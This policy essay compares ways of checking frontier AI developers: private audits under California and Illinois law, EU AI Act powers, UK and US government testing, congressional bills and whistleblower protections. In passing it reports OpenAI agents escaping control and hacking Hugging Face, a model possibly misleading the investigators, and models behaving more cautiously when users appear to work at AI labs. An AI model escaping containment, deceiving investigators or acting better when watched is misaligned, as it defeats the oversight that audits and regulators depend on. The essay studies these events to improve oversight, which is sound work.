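As amended in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would protect a model's developer if someone later sued over injury or property damage.

This protection shrank across the earlier versions of the bill recorded by CalMatters. At first, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim by showing the model had been certified when the injury happened. An amendment reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The version that reached the Senate floor in January 2026 had neither. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

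The early versions gave companies a strong reason to seek certification without requiring it. But injured people would have borne the consequences of certifiers' mistakes, and developers would have had good reason to prefer lenient certifiers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by an unqualified auditor would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not have prevented.

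Removing the shield was sensible, but it left California with a qualification for auditors and little reason for developers to hire them. A voluntary audit could even count against a company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that an audit report can show regulators where a company's practice falls short of its policies, and can become evidence in court. The California bill's sponsors may have hoped for stronger demand for audits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI, as the bill's source. One of Brundage's co-authors works at Fathom.

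OpenAI welcomed the two California laws as a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, CIO Dive reported.

### An imaginary audit

Suppose an imaginary developer, Halden, needs its first audit under the Illinois law in 2028. It chooses an auditing firm and agrees on a fee. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The firm hires specialists in cybersecurity and biology to cover gaps in its knowledge, but its lead auditor will sign the report.

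Next, the firm decides what to examine. In its safety framework, Halden promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and to show the results to a safety committee before release. The auditors choose two recent releases and one internal model to check against this promise. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditors widen the scope if they found something worrying.

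Halden lets the auditors read its unredacted test records, but only at its offices and without copying them, as the law allows. The auditors rerun some of the tests, interview members of the committee and compare the model in the test records with the one that customers use. For one release, the two differ because Halden trained the model for another three weeks after testing it and did not repeat the tests before release. The committee had therefore approved a model that nobody had tested.

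The auditors send Halden a draft that calls the missing tests a material deviation from the law, because the company did not follow its own framework. Halden points out a wrong date, replies that the extra training changed only the model's tone, and produces tests from after the release with similar scores. The auditors fix the date and add the new scores, but keep the finding because Halden had promised to test the model before release. The law requires the report to explain any deviation and the reasons for it, but sets no procedure for this exchange. Brundage and colleagues propose putting the company's objections on the record and sending serious disputes to arbitration.

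Halden must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving the final report. The rules on redaction resemble SB 53's. Halden writes the summary itself, so it could describe the missing tests as a "documentation issue". Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor confirm that the summary was fair, which Illinois does not require.

The report recommends that Halden block every release until the committee has results for the exact version customers will get. Halden doesn't have to accept the recommendation. The attorney general could sue Halden for breaking its framework, and next year's auditors could see whether anything had changed. But Halden could rewrite the framework to promise fewer tests, publish a justification and pass its next audit more easily.

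### The lack of settled standards

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards of this kind, but auditors of frontier AI do not. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reported in September that no standard existed for a rigorous audit, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted set of criteria is detailed enough. Auditing frontier AI also takes more judgement than most compliance checks. An accountant can compare a reported bank balance with the bank's own records, but no such record exists for a claim that a model can't help someone build a weapon.

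Even a carefully designed test may give inconsistent results. In August researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, so an auditor might see better behaviour than customers do. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that researchers do not know how to solve the problem.

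Defenders of auditing reply that auditors can start with the promises companies have already made. Halden's auditors did not need an agreed theory of AI safety to find that it had skipped its tests. Some rules for assessors also exist. The AEF-1 standard, for example, covers conflicts of interest and the freedom to choose methods. Standards could improve with experience, since auditors who work with several companies can compare their practices and spread the best ones. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations, and described California's laws as a small step in that direction.

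Writing detailed rules too early could also do damage. Brundage and colleagues expect rigid standards to encourage box-ticking, and loose ones to let companies look for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. They would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change as models do. The supervisory body would decide whether auditors had done enough.

These replies are convincing for audits of a company's conduct, where the evidence is mainly records and interviews, but weaker for audits of a model's safety. Until better tests exist, an auditor can often say that a company followed its procedures but not whether those procedures were adequate, and the public may not notice the difference.

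### The shortage of auditors

Few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and an audit requires many different skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot check work they do not understand.

An outside investigation of an AI incident can quickly become too much work for the people available. In the largest so far, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after they hacked Hugging Face. The investigation took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read records from about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged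 more than 70,000 messages. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading. A version of the same model had taken part in the hack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

Brundage and colleagues think the auditing profession can grow quickly if it combines people from different fields. Large accounting firms know how to run audits and specialist groups know how to test models, so they could work together under one lead auditor. Graduate students and other university researchers already have many of the technical skills and could train as auditors alongside their research. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under supervision. AI could make audits cheaper, but rising risks may call for more thorough audits that use up the savings.

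Demand for auditors may grow faster than supply. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more audits than the profession can carry out encourages corner-cutting, and they want regular public estimates of how many it can handle. The Illinois law limits demand by applying to few companies and giving them until 2028. But the companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and they will seek many of the same people. If a developer can't find a good auditor in time for the Illinois deadline, it could hire a weak one, and no state agency would have to approve the choice.

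## The case for checking by governments

People who want governments to do the checking see the weaknesses of the Illinois audit as the natural result of leaving checks to a market. They would have a public authority do the work, or at least make the final decision.

Supporters of government checks argue mainly that governments have powers private auditors lack. A private auditor sees only what the law or its contract entitles it to see, and it may lose the client if it is difficult. A government can demand documents, fine a company that withholds them and come back with more questions. If it finds a model dangerous, it can order the company to withdraw it, while an auditor can only report the danger and rely on others to act.

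Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work, a tester has to know how the weapons work, and nearly everyone who does is bound by official secrecy. For this reason, Anthropic has let the US National Nuclear Security Administration test its Claude models since 2024.

Another argument for government checking is legitimacy. No test can settle how much danger the public should accept in return for a more useful model, because that is a political choice. Unlike auditing firms, politicians answer to voters, who can dismiss them for choosing badly.

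### The European Union's powers

The European Union has given a public authority more power over frontier models than California, New York or Illinois has. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The European Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office.

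Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not settle whether the company has complied, or if there may be a systemic risk to investigate, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for refusing access or giving false information, even if its model turns out to be safe.

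These powers are so new that there is very little evidence of how firmly the Commission will use them. The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but under the act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

A scientific panel advises the AI Office and can prompt it to investigate. The Next Web reported that the panel began on 1 June 2026 with 60 independent experts. At least 80% must come from the EU or its partners in the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association, and no more than three can come from any one country. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of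 the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel gives people outside the Commission a formal way to raise problems that officials might prefer to avoid, though the Commission still decides whether to act.

Much of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

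The safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it looked for suitable evaluators early and found none, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. Companies may often rely on this second exemption because there is a shortage of auditors. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

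The act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so it is uncertain whether they cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Such internal use is what has recently worried American lawmakers most. One of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face hack was unreleased.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States also have government bodies that test models, but neither can compel developers to take part. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, try to break the models' safeguards, and study how people might lose control of AI. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is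 part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It focuses on national security risks and also assesses foreign models.

Neither body has a law of its own. Each works under the general authority of its parent institution and gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. In the following months, the two institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release.

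Under this arrangement, the developer decides whether to take part, which version of the model to hand over and how long before release to do so. It can also release the model whatever the testers find. Testers do not need the developer's permission if anyone can download the model's weights, as when CAISI assessed DeepSeek's models in 2025. The voluntary approach has an advantage, because a company may talk more freely to a tester that cannot punish it, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

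The Trump administration has mostly stayed with voluntary measures. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October 2026 that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of hacks and other problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

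### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give the federal government firmer powers. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the director of CAISI would license independent verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year, and again whenever the director asked.

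These verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the company obeyed the law. They could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute. The draft's verification rules would lapse after three years, as would its ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

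In July the sponsors moved the part on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would handle the licensing and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those requirements would address ARI's complaint about empty frameworks.

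The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two levels of checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records, staff and systems. This second check would cover models the company uses only internally.

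At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. Officials could also order a new assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

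The verifier would have to decide whether a developer had reduced its models' catastrophic risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them. There is no agreed method for calculating this, and the argument from legitimacy would reserve this kind of judgement for elected officials. The under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous, but people injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct.

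Supporters think licensing would attract better people than a government could hire. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects former engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry to become verifiers. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

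The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if a verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk, which the verifier would have to do within 72 hours of finding it. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, renewable only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but could not go to court until the order became final, except to bring constitutional claims. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

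In return, the bill would override state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. The June draft's override would have expired, but this one has no end date. In its announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the override as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

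### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had publicly called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, but safety advocates said its bill would make it harder to block them.

The early steps resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But they would only have to register with the department, not obtain a licence. The department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach the same level of harm as in SB 53, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack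 or a model that escaped its developer's control.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so the department would have to prove its case almost from scratch. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

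Other critics focused on the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for them. Because the draft also overrode state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules later.

Some of this criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Both bills override state laws, and both use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on developers' security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. The more serious disagreement is over who decides to stop a model and how much evidence they need.

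Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state laws to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds of harm.

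He conceded less on blocking. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government can never use it. He compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary, while a loss of control over AI might be permanent, and he would let the government take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company.

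Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also published a letter asking for federal rules on all frontier developers. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (1 December 2026) says that his proposals had met with "a chilly reception" outside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the leaked text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

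### What happens after a failed check

| Arrangement | Status | What a bad result can lead to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Orders to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Operating by agreement | Advice to the developer and the government | The developer |
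| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Referral to attorneys general; civil penalties | Prosecutors and courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Suspension for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days; fines and prison for defying an order | Secretary of commerce, with court review of final orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | A court order blocking the model | A federal judge |

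Suppose a model from Halden, the imaginary developer, is already in use when an evaluator concludes on a Monday that it could help a novice release a dangerous virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to tell the secretary of commerce by Thursday, and the secretary could suspend the model that day. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would learn of the finding just as quickly, but Halden could keep selling the model until the department had built a case and persuaded a judge. The European Commission could eventually order a recall, but would normally demand information and evaluate the model first. A British or CAISI tester who found the same problem could only urge Halden to fix it.

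The Hugging Face hack would have been a harder case. OpenAI would probably have had to report it to the government within 72 hours, because the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The secretary would have been less likely to order the models suspended, since that would have required finding an impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

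### Objections to government checking

Governments may not have the staff for this work, as Brundage and colleagues point out in their case for private auditors, and high salaries at AI companies make hiring harder. The UK institute is the best counterexample. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service, and has recruited from leading developers, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. The EU and the FRONTIER Act reduce the problem by letting outside experts do some of the testing. But officials still have to know enough to spot a bad verifier, and the Act would give a new office only 180 days to write the licensing rules.

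Political pressure is a harder problem, because an administration could use a power to suspend models against a company it disliked, or leave a friendly company alone. Anthropic has reason to worry about being targeted. In the summer of 2026 it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Mowshowitz argues that the government can already take down a model in practice, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal procedure would be better than an improvised one.

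The FRONTIER Act tries to provide that procedure. It would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to state reasons and send each order to Congress within three days. This is a better answer to abuse than Anthropic's court petition, because it limits the government without leaving a dangerous model in use while the dispute is settled. But an administration could avoid these limits by giving another reason for restricting a model, and the secretary could ignore a verifier's warning, since the bill allows orders but never requires them.

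Public authorities are also slow. The EU passed its act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules on frontier models until 2026. By then, developers had replaced their models several times. American rules could become outdated just as quickly. The under secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. Emergency orders are the main answer to this objection, but they are faster only because court review comes later, so a wrongly suspended company could lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence.

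Finally, a government that knows a great deal about a model may tell the public very little. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would be confidential, and verifiers' assessments for officials would be exempt from public-records requests. Supporters can reply that secrecy persuades companies to hand over sensitive material, and that the bill would still make developers publish a redacted copy of each assessment. That is more than CAISI's agreements guarantee. But voters can hold officials to account only for decisions they hear about. The secretary would have to publish only final orders, so the government could suspend a model for up to 45 days without publicly explaining why.

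## The case for protecting employees who report risks

Auditors see what a company shows them. Halden's auditors found the missing tests because they happened to pick that release. They might never have learned of a model that nobody mentioned, or of a test that researchers reran until the score looked acceptable. The researchers would know, and they already have the access that auditors have to negotiate. Supporters of whistleblower protection want these employees to be able to tell someone in authority without losing their jobs or savings.

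Congress has tended to pass whistleblower laws too late. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed Enron's collapse and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the financial crisis of 2008. They argue that lawmakers need not wait for a disaster in AI, because they have already seen how AI companies keep insiders quiet. (Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises employees of frontier developers.)

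### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the evidence lawmakers have seen for protecting employees who report risks comes from events at OpenAI. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, it wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. He refused, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered him little protection.

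The threat was powerful because employees at many leading AI developers receive much of their income as shares. While a company is private, they usually can't sell those shares on the open market, so they depend on sales that the company organises. This control over their wealth gives the company leverage when it asks them to sign agreements.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to promise not to punish employees who went public after other routes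 had failed.

### Dangers that break no law

The signatories also noticed a gap in the law. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal. An employee who believes a new model could help someone make a nerve agent has no violation to report if the company has followed every rule.

The United States has no single law that protects all whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for other workers mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception.

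Lawmakers can outlaw more kinds of dangerous conduct, which gives employees a violation to report, or they can protect reports of danger even if no one has broken the law. The European Union has mostly outlawed more conduct, the main proposals in Congress would protect reports of danger, and California's SB 53 does some of both.

### Five questions for a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law must specify who can claim protection, what they can report, whom they can tell, how sure they must be and what they get if their employer retaliates. The table compares SB 53, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* and the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive on these points. AGORA reproduces the full text of SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate bill with members of both parties in May 2025. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the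 Act's rules from August 2026.

| Question | SB 53 (in force) | Grassley's bill (proposed) | EU directive, for breaches of the AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim protection? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers and trainees, and people who help them report |
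| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
| Whom can they tell? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public |
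| How sure must they be? | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true |
| What do they get? | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Their job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

Two other federal proposals resemble Grassley's bill. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. The whistleblower section of the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House discussion draft, opens with the same ban on retaliation, almost word for word.

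Grassley's bill would cover far more workplaces than SB 53, which protects employees only at frontier developers. The bill would apply to almost any business that pays someone for work, so it could protect a hospital employee who reported a dangerous diagnostic system.

SB 53 and the federal bill use the same rule of proof. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The federal bill borrows this rule from aviation law.

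SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in them. If a company retaliates, a court can order it to stop while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from reporting.

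Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects someone who goes to the press, so neither would have solved Kokotajlo's problem. OpenAI's agreement would have taken away his freedom to criticise the company in public. Under either measure, a company could still ask departing employees to give up that freedom, as long as they could still talk to the authorities. The EU directive comes closer to what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted, because it protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger.

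### Catastrophe or substantial danger

The most important difference between California's law, SB 53, and the federal proposals is how serious a danger must be before an employee can safely report it. The texts use nearly the same phrase, but under SB 53 the "specific and substantial danger" must result from a catastrophic risk, so the law's minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, applies.

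The federal proposals have no such minimum. An employee who believed that a chatbot was encouraging suicidal teenagers could report it as a danger to public health, even though no single incident would involve 50 people. Grassley's bill also covers dangers to national security, which SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not mention. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal wording because frontier AI risks are uncertain, and note that courts have never read it as requiring a catastrophe.

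The word "specific" still excludes some reports. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a 2010 case about a police chief who had warned of understaffing. An employee who could name a faulty safeguard would probably meet that test, but one who feared that the company's models might escape human control within ten years might not. That kind of fear led some of the letter's signatories to speak up.

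SB 53 partly makes up for its high harm threshold by also protecting reports that a developer has broken the law's other rules, whatever the likely harm. A large developer violates the law if it breaks a promise in its safety framework, so vaguer frameworks would leave employees with less they can safely report.

### An engineer and an insecure test environment

Sayidali and colleagues imagine that an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape that led to the Hugging Face hack and warned the government. They conclude it is unclear whether existing law would have protected the employee. The answer depends on details, which Halden can supply.

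Suppose a Halden engineer maintains the sealed network on which the company's models attempt hacking tasks. She discovers that a server for downloading software also gives the models a route to the open internet. On Friday the company plans to test a new model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws. Her manager tells her the repair can wait until after the launch. She writes to the state attorney general and a federal agency, and Halden fires her.

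Under SB 53, Halden's lawyers would first look at her job. If she is on the security team, she probably counts as someone responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If her job is to keep the servers running, they could argue that she does not.

They would next argue about the danger. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's escape from control, but Halden could point out that the Hugging Face hack hurt nobody. The engineer could reply that she needed only reasonable cause to believe in a foreseeable risk, and that a more capable model might reach a hospital or a power grid. A court might agree with her, but she had to decide whether to write the letter without knowing if it would.

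Her position would be much stronger if Halden's framework promised to run hacking tests only on isolated networks. The faulty server would then violate SB 53, and she wouldn't have to argue that it posed a catastrophic risk. Even if she weren't a covered employee under SB 53, California's general whistleblower law would protect her for reporting the violation. If the framework promised only "appropriate" security, she would have to rely on the argument about hospitals and power grids.

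Grassley's bill would protect her, whatever her job title, if she reasonably believed that Halden had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. She could name the server, the model and the day of the test, and her manager's answer would be good evidence of the failure. But if she had written to the agency before telling anyone at Halden, the company could have used the bill's wording to argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

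She would have another ground for her report if an intruder could use the same route to steal the model. The bill protects reports of any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, regardless of how much harm would follow.

To enforce these rights, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back and double back pay. SB 53 provides less money, but it would let her ask a state court for a temporary order early in the case. Neither text would protect her for warning Hugging Face or another likely victim directly. In the EU, her protection might depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model Halden has not released, which is uncertain.

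Congress could make it easier for employees to report insecure test environments by regulating those environments. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add such rules to the act after the Hugging Face hack. An insecure test environment could then violate federal law, and Grassley's bill would let employees report the violation regardless of how serious the danger was.

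### How few employees SB 53 covers

SB 53's definition of a covered employee has attracted the sharpest criticism. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The California Legislature dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Its summary refers to stronger protection for "employees reporting AI safety violations", which sounds much broader than the final definition.

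That definition leaves out contractors and probably most of a developer's staff. An engineer who trains models may know that the company released a different version from the one it tested. A lawyer may have watched executives soften a risk report, and someone in finance may have seen the safety team lose its budget. None of them is clearly responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company also writes the job descriptions, so it has some influence over who qualifies.

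The definition is slightly less restrictive than it looks, because it covers the people most likely to understand a serious danger and the law requires courts to interpret it liberally. Everyone else keeps the right to report legal violations, including breaches of SB 53. But SB 53 does not protect them when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, which was the complaint in the 2024 letter.

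Employees may also find it hard to tell whether they are covered. Developers must inform covered employees of their rights, either with notices in the workplace or in writing every year. A company that chooses written notices has to decide who should receive them, and an employee who doesn't get one may assume they aren't protected and stay silent.

From January 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on the whistleblower reports it has reviewed. A very low number could mean that the definition is too narrow or that employees had little to report.

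### Gaps in the federal proposals

The federal proposals would cover more people, but Sayidali and colleagues find three weaknesses in them.

The proposals deal with confidentiality agreements only after an employee has spoken up. Under Grassley's bill, no contract can take away a whistleblower's rights or force a retaliation claim into private arbitration. But an employee deciding whether to speak may not know that, or may fear an expensive lawsuit even with a good chance of winning. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad agreements discourage reports even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

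In finance, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits companies from imposing agreements that would stop someone from reporting to the SEC, even if the agreements never silence anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

California's SB 53 already bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the authorities. On this point it is stronger than the federal proposals, though only for the few employees it covers. Congress could combine California's ban with the federal proposals' wider definition of who is protected.

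The proposals also leave out people whom the developer does not pay, such as academics who test models in their own time, and may leave out some paid evaluators. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Grassley's bill, concludes that the bill meets most of the requirements for strong legislation but could leave contracted evaluators, among others, exposed. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work. A developer that hires an evaluation firm pays the firm rather than its staff, so the developer could argue that it does not employ the person who found the danger.

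Gitau and colleagues also point out that Grassley's bill protects reports about violations of federal law but not of state law. So far, the binding American rules on frontier developers have come from the states. To be protected by the bill, an employee who told a federal agency that a company had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework would still have to show a substantial and specific danger. Their analysis also suggests changes to the bill's penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

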